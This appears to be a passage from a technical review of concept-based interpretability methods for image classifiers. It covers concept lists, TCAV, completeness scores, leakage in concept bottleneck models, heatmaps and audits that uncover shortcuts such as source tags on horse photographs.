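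A badly matched set can also produce nonsense. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, examined a bird classifier with ADE20k and found units that matched "pool table" and "car". They then used bird photographs, a list of concepts written for the task and a program that outlines those concepts in the images. A hundred people rated how relevant the explanations were from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.51 for the ADE20k explanations and 4.30 for the new ones.

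### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this was plausible by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from a network's features. They scored the results with normalised average precision, which allows rare and common categories to be compared fairly. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

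The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five concepts with the largest weights in its explanation all scored lower, meaning they were harder to recognise than the room: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All ten scene classes in this comparison had at least one concept among their top five that was harder to recognise than the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

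That rule seems too strict to me for choosing which concepts to test. Several weak cues can add up to a strong one, so a network could recognise bathrooms well from unreliable evidence of toilets, showers and bathtubs.

The scene classes had thousands of training images each, while some concepts had just over ten. A low score is a good reason to doubt a concept's weight, but not to leave the concept off the list.

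### Long enough to cover the model, short enough to read

Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked 125 people, most with little knowledge of machine learning, to use such explanations. Each person saw a photograph and ticked the concepts in it. The screen showed the resulting scores for four classes, and the person guessed which class the model had chosen. One group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

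| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Match with the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the ticked concepts produced the highest score for the model's class. Participants who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so the errors came from people failing to recognise concepts. Results varied widely between participants, and the small advantage of concept explanations over example images may not be real.

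The participants also chose between explanations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, with a chart showing how often each was correct. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, chosen by 33%, and only 6% chose 64. Developers debugging a model might accept more concepts.

A list of 32 concepts cannot cover much of what a scene classifier might use, but a list of 1,197 is too long to read, so it is practical to search a long list and report a short one. This works well if a few concepts account for most of the model's behaviour. But if a network recognises kitchens from sixty objects with similar weights, any ten of them will give a poor description. A short report should therefore include how often its concepts predict the model's answer on new images, compared with the full list.

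### Combinations of concepts

Sometimes a model depends on one concept only when another is present. Suppose flowers raise a vase classifier's score by 0.20 when the vase stands on a table, and have no effect otherwise. If one photograph in ten shows the vase on a table, the average effect of flowers is only 0.02, which is easy to miss.

Testing every combination of concepts quickly becomes impractical. A list of 1,190 concepts makes 1,190 × 1,189 / 2 = 707,455 pairs and about 280 million triples. At the 5% level, over 35,000 irrelevant pairs would pass the test by chance, and the Bonferroni threshold for each pair would be about 0.00000007. Many combinations also appear in very few images. If two unrelated concepts each appear in 2% of ADE20k's images, only about eight images will have both.

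In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection with AND, OR and NOT, so the label for a single unit can be a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They used beam search, which first ranks the single concepts by overlap with the unit and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these by one more concept in every possible way, keeps the best ten formulas, and repeats.

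With up to ten concepts per formula, the average overlap rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of that increase is automatic, since a search that allows longer formulas can always keep the short one if it finds nothing better. But the longer formulas also corrected some labels. Network Dissection had labeled one unit a "bullring" detector, but the longer formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, so the unit evidently responded to sports fields in general.

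Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks. Combining concepts partly made up for the missing concept, but a person had to recognize what the combination meant.

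Beam search can miss the best formula because it may drop a concept that scores poorly alone before trying it in a useful combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. With formulas of up to three concepts, they found that beam search missed the best formula for 9% to 39% of units, depending on the network. The gains in overlap were small (in one network, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077), but the meaning could change. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. The better formula was "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit".

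On Broden, the exact search took 5,768 seconds per unit, about as long as ordinary beam search. At that rate, searching a layer of 512 units one at a time would take about 34 days. A faster beam search, guided by estimates of the possible overlap, took about two minutes per unit.

### How good are generated lists?

Much of the recent evidence comes from research on concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts and then choose a class using only those scores. Such a model can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. Tapli and colleagues built some models with random strings as concepts and others with terms from Roman law, and both kinds correctly classified over 85% of images on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

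Nonsense words can seem to explain a class perfectly because a weighted sum of enough word scores can reproduce any linear function of the network's features. For example, if a class score equals the first feature, z₁, and two nonsense words have the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, then half of the first plus half of the second is exactly z₁. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step before the concept scores, accuracy with irrelevant words fell by about 25 points.

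Linear explanations that take their concept scores from CLIP have the same weakness, because those scores are also linear in CLIP's image features. Good predictions on new images are therefore much weaker evidence for a concept list when CLIP scores the concepts than when people label them.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check to run before using a list. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores from a vision-language model, convert the scores to proportions p that add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

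H = −Σ p ln p

H is low if a few concepts stand out and rises to ln 100, or about 4.61, if all 100 are equal. Raising e to the power H gives a rough effective number of concepts. For the ImageNet images, this number is about 39 for a relevant list, 90 for a list about Roman law and 96 for random strings. For birds, it is 74 for a list of attributes labelled by people, not far below the 89 for Roman law. The result depends on the vision-language model, so Tapli and colleagues advise repeating the check for each one. The check also measures only whether the concepts fit the images, and a classifier may ignore a concept that fits perfectly.

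Even a good list needs correct labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three vision-language models with human ones. On birds, the best model was right 97% of the time when it reported a concept, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On celebrity faces, the best model's figures were 69% and 67%. On computer-drawn shapes, the figures were 32% and 30% for the model with the highest precision, while another model found 64% of the concepts present but was right only 18% of the time when it reported one. These models were small, and current ones would probably do better, but the large differences between datasets are a reason to check a sample of labels by hand.

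Generated lists also vary from run to run. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) produced five lists for the same 100 classes and found only moderate overlap in meaning. Filtering cut the average from 26.42 concepts per class to 17.49. *PriCBMs* (2026) had three AI models rate concepts for correctness, visibility and specificity, and a carefully selected list scored higher than an unselected one. Researchers can use these ratings to remove bad phrases, but not to determine which concepts a classifier uses.

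Making the concept list longer does not reliably improve it. *DisParQ* (2026), which learns its concepts from images, varied their number from 1,024 to 8,192 and found that the concepts did not consistently get better as the number grew.

### Building a list

1. Combine several sources. Start with expert concepts and a labelled dataset, then add phrases from a language model and from a vision-language model that has seen the training images. Run the language model more than once and pool the results. Add backgrounds, lighting, viewpoint, printed text and image quality by hand.

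2. Remove phrases that contain the class name, since "vase shape" explains nothing about "vase". *Concept Flow Models* (2026) does this with a text search, and also drops any phrase whose CLIP similarity to an earlier one is above 0.9. Look through the deletions, because opposites such as "bright room" and "dark room" can have similar scores.

3. Split compound concepts. The cleaning instructions in *VIGOR* (2026) ask whether a concept is just a combination of two or three others already on the list.

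4. Drop concepts that the images don't show. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) averages CLIP's five highest scores for each concept and sets a minimum. Using only the top five keeps rare concepts, such as a ruler that appears in a handful of photographs.

5. Choose test images that resemble the training images, and retrain the final layer to check the match. If a second suitable set exists, repeat the analysis and treat any concept that appears in only one of the two explanations as doubtful.

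6. Add some nonsense words or irrelevant concepts as controls. If they score as well as the real ones, the test isn't measuring what the names suggest.

7. Test single concepts first, and add combinations only where there is a reason to expect them, such as two objects that often appear together.

8. Revise the list after looking at the results. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed a unit that seemed to respond to shops, although ADE20k has no such label and the explanation had settled on "trade name". They added the missing concept and the overlap rose. Had the new concept fitted worse than the old one, the search would have ignored it.

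9. Report at most 32 concepts, preferably fewer, and publish the full list with them, so that readers can see which attributes the test could not have found.

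## Finding out what the list has missed

Test results don't show whether an important concept is missing from the list, however carefully someone built it. TCAV tests each concept separately, so adding flowers to the list doesn't change any other concept's score. A ranking also always has a top entry, even if nothing on the list matters much to the model.

Linear explanations fit the weights of all the concepts together, so leaving one off the list can distort the weights of the others. In the example of the hundred vases, omitting bright light raised the weight of flowers from 0.07 to 0.30. In other cases, nothing in the results shows that a concept is missing.

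### Planting a shortcut

To test whether people would notice such a gap, Adebayo and colleagues trained models with a known defect. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal unrelated to the task to the training images of a single class. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group. In other versions, the signal was a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

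They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it now assigned more than 85% of these images to the linked class. A normal model had to stay below 10% for all three signals and every class. This tests dependence directly, but it was possible only because they knew which signal to add.

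For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues fitted each concept vector 100 times, then tested whether the TCAV scores of faulty and normal models could come from the same distribution. The scores differed significantly when the tag or the stripes were on the list. Blur was difficult to detect even when they included it as a concept.

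The ordinary concepts alone gave no significant difference for any of the three signals. An auditor who tested only a sensible list of medical concepts would have had no reason to suspect the faulty model. The scores may still have differed by an amount too small for the test to detect. But TCAV avoided false alarms, whereas heatmaps often highlighted the signal in models that didn't use it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried cutting the images into segments automatically, which might have turned up concepts nobody had listed. The tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the approach didn't work for stripes or blur.

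They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one group knew in advance which shortcuts might be present. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
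|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the explanations. The explanations did raise some doubt, since the median rating was 3 with each of them and 4 with predictions alone. Among informed participants, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the model. Small differences between medians may not mean much, however, since informed participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the normal one.

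### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty model. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and random guessing would give 50%.

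For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. The judge learned from the explanations from 70 models of each kind, then classified those from the other 30 of each kind. They ran this experiment with two collections of computer-drawn images.

The judge was right 72–100% of the time with heatmaps, 68–89% with influential training images and 57–74% with a concept method. On images that had no planted signal and came from unaffected classes, it was still right 56–65% of the time with the concept method, slightly better than chance. With heatmaps of such images from the second collection, it was right at least 98% of the time, although a person would see nothing suspicious in them.

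This is good evidence that a shortcut can change explanations of apparently unrelated images. It doesn't give auditors a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the judge had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it had to detect. An auditor usually has one model and no labelled examples of its defect. Cardozo and colleagues also used a different concept method from TCAV, and in their discussion they treat the planted signal as one of the concepts. An auditor who didn't know about the signal could not have listed it. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues.

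The approach could still be useful to someone who suspects a particular kind of defect and has the resources to train many small models with and without it. For an unexpected defect, it is more practical to measure how much of the model's behaviour the list fails to reproduce.

### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain a model's predictions. They propose a *completeness score*:

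completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (the model's accuracy − chance)

Computing completeness starts with measuring how strongly each concept vector is present in an image's activations. A small network trained for this purpose turns those strengths back into a full set of activations, and the rest of the original model makes its prediction from them. Suppose a classifier of 50 animals is right 90% of the time normally and 64% of the time when it uses only the concepts. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, so completeness is (0.64 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.70.

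A completeness score of 0.70 does not mean the list contains 70% of the relevant concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, someone who knows about all but one can only guess the answer. Completeness stays at 0 until the list includes every concept, then jumps to 1.

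The score can also be too high, because enough random directions could preserve most of the information the model uses. Computing the score for as many random directions as there are concepts on the list gives a baseline.

If completeness is low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends labelling more concepts, but the score doesn't show which ones to add.

### Separating the labelled part from the rest

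Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, offer a way to look for them. Their method predicts the model's own answers, including its mistakes, in two stages:

class scores = W·A(x) + V·U·f(x)

A(x) lists the human labels for image x as 1s and 0s. The first stage fits the weights W so that the labels alone predict as many of the model's answers as possible. The second stage keeps W fixed and adds information from f(x), the network's last set of features. U compresses these features into a few unlabelled ones, and V gives their weights. If both stages ran together, the second could copy the network's final layer, leaving nothing for the labels to explain.

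A network that only distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes was easy to explain. Six labels (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) predicted 95.7% of its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the final layer using all the network's features and found that the highest possible figure on these test images was 97.7%.

With 16 kinds of scene, the labels predicted only 46.2% of the model's answers, and the ceiling was 78.0%. Adding eight unlabelled features raised the share predicted to just over 75%. The answers then divide roughly as follows.

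| Part of the model's answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the labels | 46.2% |
| Gained by adding eight unlabelled features | about 29% |
| Within reach of the network's features, but still missing | about 3% |
| Above the ceiling for these images | 22.0% |

Only part of the unexplained 53.8% can be due to the list. Even all the network's features left 22.0% unrecovered on these images, so the labels fell 78.0 − 46.2 = 31.8 points short of what was achievable.

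Even the 46.2% may overstate how well the labels explain the model. The labels recovered 99% of the model's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven of the other classes, and homes and hotels were especially common in the test images. If 30% of the model's answers were "home or hotel", for example, an explanation that always gave this answer, without using any concepts, would match the model 30% of the time. The labels would then recover only (46.2 − 30) / (78.0 − 30), or 34%, of the achievable improvement over that baseline. A breakdown by class is therefore more informative than the total.

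The unlabelled features can suggest what to add to the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the most extreme values for each feature and found groups such as castle-like buildings and people eating. Someone can name such a group, label it and run the first stage again. The name is only a guess about what the images have in common.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition, an earlier method from Bolei Zhou and colleagues, does something similar for a single prediction. It divides a class score into contributions from named concepts and a *residual*. If an image's score for "vase" is 8.0, with 3.5 from flowers and 2.5 from a table, the residual is 2.0, a quarter of the score. One can sort images by residual and look at those with the largest. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that their own residual is easier to examine because it has only a few dimensions, while the one in Interpretable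 Basis Decomposition has many.

### Reading the unexplained share

A large unexplained share means that a weighted sum of the labels doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. The cause may be a missing concept, inaccurate labels, or a combination of listed concepts that a weighted sum cannot express. If a concept is missing, the size of the share doesn't indicate whether that concept is a shortcut. Bowling alleys, for example, were another group among the unlabelled features, and they are a sensible cue for an indoor leisure scene.

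A small unexplained share is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because a listed concept may account for the effect of a missing one that it correlates with. Rare attributes also barely change the unexplained share. If a hospital tag appears in five of 1,000 test images, leaving it off the list can add at most half a percentage point. If no test image has a tag, leaving it off adds nothing, and the list could look complete even for a model that misclassifies almost any tagged X-ray. The test images therefore need to include the unusual features found in the training images, and the few images that the explanation gets wrong are worth inspecting even when the unexplained share is small.

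### Models that must use the list

Another approach is to build a concept bottleneck model, whose first part scores the concepts on the list and whose second part chooses a class from those scores alone. In principle, nothing outside the list affects the decision. A user can see which concepts led to an answer, correct a wrong score and get a new answer.

This requires training a new model, so it doesn't reveal what an existing classifier depends on. The new model can also use information that isn't on the list, a problem called *leakage*.

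Leakage is possible because most concept bottleneck models pass on "soft" concept values, such as 0.91, rather than a yes or no. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings. If the first part of the model gives crows 0.91 for "black wings" and ravens 0.94, the second part can tell them apart by a difference unrelated to whether their wings are black. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that training allows this because it rewards each value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise the value for carrying other information.

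Researchers can measure leakage by comparing the predicted concept ĉ with the true label c:

leakage = max( 0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y) )

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the only classes are crows and ravens, the true label "black wings" doesn't help distinguish them, but the soft value identifies the species completely, so leakage is 1, the maximum.

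### How much gets through

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence of an incomplete concept list. One of its datasets has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A classifier given the true concept labels reached about 12% accuracy, so the list lacks most of the information needed for the task.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
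| Classifier using the true concept labels | about 12% |
| Bottleneck models with yes-or-no concepts | 9–10% |
| Bottleneck models with soft concepts | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | 77% |

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. By that measure, the best soft model here leaked about 63 points. Its concept predictions were 98% accurate, so checking them would not have revealed the leakage.

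The yes-or-no models leaked almost nothing but were useless for this task. With a better list, they lose much less accuracy. On bird photographs with 112 concepts, they reached 72–73%, about the same as the ordinary network.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states the opposite, that yes-or-no values leak more than soft ones, and cites a 2021 study. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the same study as demonstrating leakage through soft values. The measurements by Alshami and colleagues support this second reading.

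Ramaswamy and colleagues had found signs of the same problem by applying their two-stage method to a soft bottleneck model for birds. The true concept labels predicted only 29.4% of its answers, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary network. Adding eight unlabelled features raised the bottleneck model's figure to over 80%, so the low result wasn't simply due to a lack of test images. The bottleneck had apparently made the model depend only slightly more on the listed concepts.

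Almudévar and colleagues propose penalizing a model during training for any information in a concept value that goes beyond the concept. But in the tests by Alshami and colleagues, a model trained this way still reached 72% on the dataset with 40 concepts, which is impossible without substantial leakage. A stronger penalty might reduce the leakage, but would presumably lower accuracy somewhat.

A low leakage score isn't always a good sign either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored close to zero because it predicted the class directly from the image instead of from its concepts. Other tests can help catch such cases. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The labels are then useless for recognising the class, so any accuracy above chance must come from other information. A second test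 replaces a trained model's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was using extra information in its own values. One design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly in these tests.

### Whether to allow a side channel

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, because real lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that can use only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. In one experiment on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%. The second model's training also rewarded correct answers when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, which encouraged the model to keep using the concepts.

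For a given class, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage trained from different random starting points. The extra values had therefore not displaced the named concepts as the most heavily weighted inputs. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is a good argument for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but it helps less with finding unknown dependences, since a shortcut could be among the 500 unlabelled values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate. A separate channel at least makes the problem easier to study than leakage hidden inside the concept values, because an investigator can switch the channel off, count how many answers change and look at the images affected.

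Even a bottleneck without leakage can miss something the model depends on, because the list of concepts doesn't show how the model recognises each one. Alshami and colleagues tested bird models on synthetic pictures in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the yes-or-no models did no better than the best soft ones. They suggest that the models had memorised which attributes go with which species. A model may therefore report "black wings" because of the shape of the beak, and the list of concepts behind its answer would not include the beak.

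## Inspecting a model by hand

A person who looks at what a model does can notice an attribute that nobody put on a list. For the vase classifier, an inspection might go like this:

1. Sort the photographs by their score for "vase". Look at the exemplars, at the vases with the lowest scores and at the errors. A bouquet in a bucket that the model calls a vase is often more informative than another correct answer.

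2. Make heatmaps for some of these photographs, to see which areas affected the score.

3. Synthesise images that excite the class score, or a unit that contributes to it.

4. Write down a guess that could turn out to be wrong, such as "flowers raise the score even when there is no vase".

5. Test the guess on photographs of flowers without vases, or edit flowers into and out of pictures.

The first three steps only suggest candidates. In the last step, edited pictures are a stronger test than chosen photographs, which may differ in other ways too.

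### How heatmaps are made

The simplest heatmap, often called a saliency map, colours each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. These maps tend to be speckled. TCAV computes the same kind of gradient for units instead of pixels.

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works with a late convolutional layer, where each unit k produces a coarse map Aₖ of activations. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight gₖ, then computes

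heat at a position = max( 0, Σ gₖ · Aₖ(position) )

Suppose that at one position a petal unit has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and a shelf unit has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.2. The heat there is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The program then enlarges the coarse map to the size of the photograph.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output score among the input pixels. It works backwards from the output, splitting each unit's share among the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the score.

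All these methods show which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part mattered. If a heatmap is brightest over a bouquet, the model may be responding to petals, to the colour red or to a fine texture. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) describe a unit whose heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. When they altered the photograph to increase the unit's activation, the wires became more prominent, so the unit was evidently responding to wires. An attribute such as colour balance is even harder to see in a heatmap because it has no particular location.

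A heatmap may also look fine because the shortcut is missing from that photograph. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that sensible heatmaps for single images therefore cannot show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training pictures. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that picture could not reveal the patch because the picture did not contain it. Tracing the error to the most influential training image, and then to the pixels responsible within it, revealed the patch.

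A heatmap can sometimes highlight a shortcut's location even in pictures that don't contain the shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that learned to label any picture with a white square in the corner as an automobile. On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap was at the square's location 96% of the time for a saliency map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the brightest point was still at that location 56% and 92% of the time. An inspector would wonder why the heatmap highlighted an empty corner, but would still have to work out what the model detects there.

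In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used a stricter measure and got much worse results. They planted small pictures as triggers, ran 16 heatmap tools on images that contained them, and compared the whole heatmap with the area the trigger covered. Most of the tools did little or no better than a simple program that outlines edges. A heatmap can peak on a trigger and still highlight much of the rest of the image, which is a problem for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

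### Images made to excite a unit

*Feature visualisation* creates a new picture that strongly activates a unit. The program starts from random noise or plain grey and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases the activation a(x):

new x = x + η ∇a(x)

η sets the size of the step. Left alone, this process often produces something that looks like noise to a person but excites the unit strongly. Most tools therefore shift and rotate the picture between steps, or limit how far it can move from its starting point. Others use a *robust* network, which has been trained to resist tiny misleading changes and gives more recognisable pictures.

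If dogs' eyes always appear with dogs' faces, photographs cannot show which of the two excites a unit. A synthesised picture could in principle show this, because it might contain only eyes. But the settings that make the picture readable also affect what it shows.

### The tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found one of the best-known shortcuts by comparing a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both were accurate on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either.

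However, the two models' LRP heatmaps looked completely different for some horse photographs. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked more closely at the photographs and found a tag in that corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and nobody had noticed this before.

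To test the guess, they cut the tag out of horse photographs, which considerably weakened the older model's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the network's. They also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, which would have looked the same if the model had been using the grass in that corner.

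The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse who seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Hans had learned to read subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Many researchers now call a model that uses a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor.

### Inspecting all of ImageNet

The horse photographs came from a dataset with 20 classes. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a typical network has about 2,000 units in the layer before the class scores, so nobody can inspect every combination of class and unit. Two groups therefore used a program to select what people would see.

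Singla and Feizi ranked a robust network's units by their average contribution to each class score and kept the top five for each class. For each unit, crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, with heatmaps, and versions altered to increase its activation. Five workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as spurious for that class if most of them chose a separate object or the background. Across 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 units to be spurious.

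They then used each unit's activation maps to mark the relevant areas in many more photographs, giving a collection of 52,521 images. Adding noise to those areas tests whether other models depend on them. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise in any area judged spurious lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any area judged part of the bird lowered it by less than 5%.

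*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes. For 15 classes, workers judged all five units spurious. A second check tested whether the units highlighted the same attribute in a larger set of photographs. It confirmed 96% of the units judged part of the object but only 87% of those judged spurious, which were the findings that mattered most.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used combinations of units instead. For each class, they found the directions in which the training photographs' contributions to the class score varied most. They synthesised a picture for each of the top 128 directions and kept the ten whose pictures the model most confidently assigned to the class. A machine-learning researcher looked at each picture, along with five training photographs and heatmaps. A direction counted as spurious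 only if the synthesised picture mainly showed something other than the object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted it.

| | Extended Salient ImageNet | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shown for each class | 5 units | 10 combinations of units |
| Judges | 5 crowd workers per unit | 1 researcher, checked by a second person |
| Judged spurious | 630 | 322 |
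| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The totals differ partly because the researchers were looking for different things. Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for *harmful* features, which can make a model predict a class when the object is absent. To confirm some of them, they searched a collection of nine million photographs for images with the feature but without the object. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 images that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the wrong class. The models labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

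The photographs are real, so clumsy editing cannot have caused the errors. The collection shows that a feeder can trigger "hummingbird", but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the images were chosen partly based on the models' mistakes. The search also turned up many red flowers, so "bird feeder" was too narrow a name for what the model used.

Letting a program choose the pictures can also hide a shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues applied the top-five-units method to hummingbirds and found that the photographs selected for each unit were very similar, and none revealed the feeder. Their own directions were more varied because the method requires them to be at right angles to each other.

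### Dermatologists describing generated changes

Doctors may recognise attributes that a crowd worker can't name. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to help audit five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them from phone apps. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

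The researchers trained an image generator for each classifier and each of two photograph collections. The generator made two versions of a mole photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Training rewarded the generator for making realistic images that stayed close to the original, and for changing only what affected the classifier's output. The dermatologists first removed images with visible flaws, leaving versions of 192 photographs for every classifier.

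Each dermatologist then saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it considered malignant. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described the differences, using their own words for the first 100 pairs. DeGrave and colleagues grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but kept a box for anything new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

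The most common difference was darker pigment in the mole, which doctors also treat as a warning sign. But the dermatologists also noticed differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots and a pinker tint. For one classifier, they noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs from one collection.

Pinkness was easy to test because a program can alter an image's colour without altering anything else. DeGrave and colleagues changed the colours of 20,260 images and found that making them pinker shifted one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the descriptions had suggested. They couldn't reliably edit most of the other attributes, so the evidence for those is weaker. For example, the generator sometimes darkened the background skin, which could mean that the classifier depended on skin tone, lighting or both.

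Realistic generated images don't remove this ambiguity. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, but a realistic image can still change two features at once.

### Do synthesised images help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this by showing participants example pictures that excited a unit strongly or weakly, then asking which of two new photographs would excite it more. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthesised and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between specialists and others.

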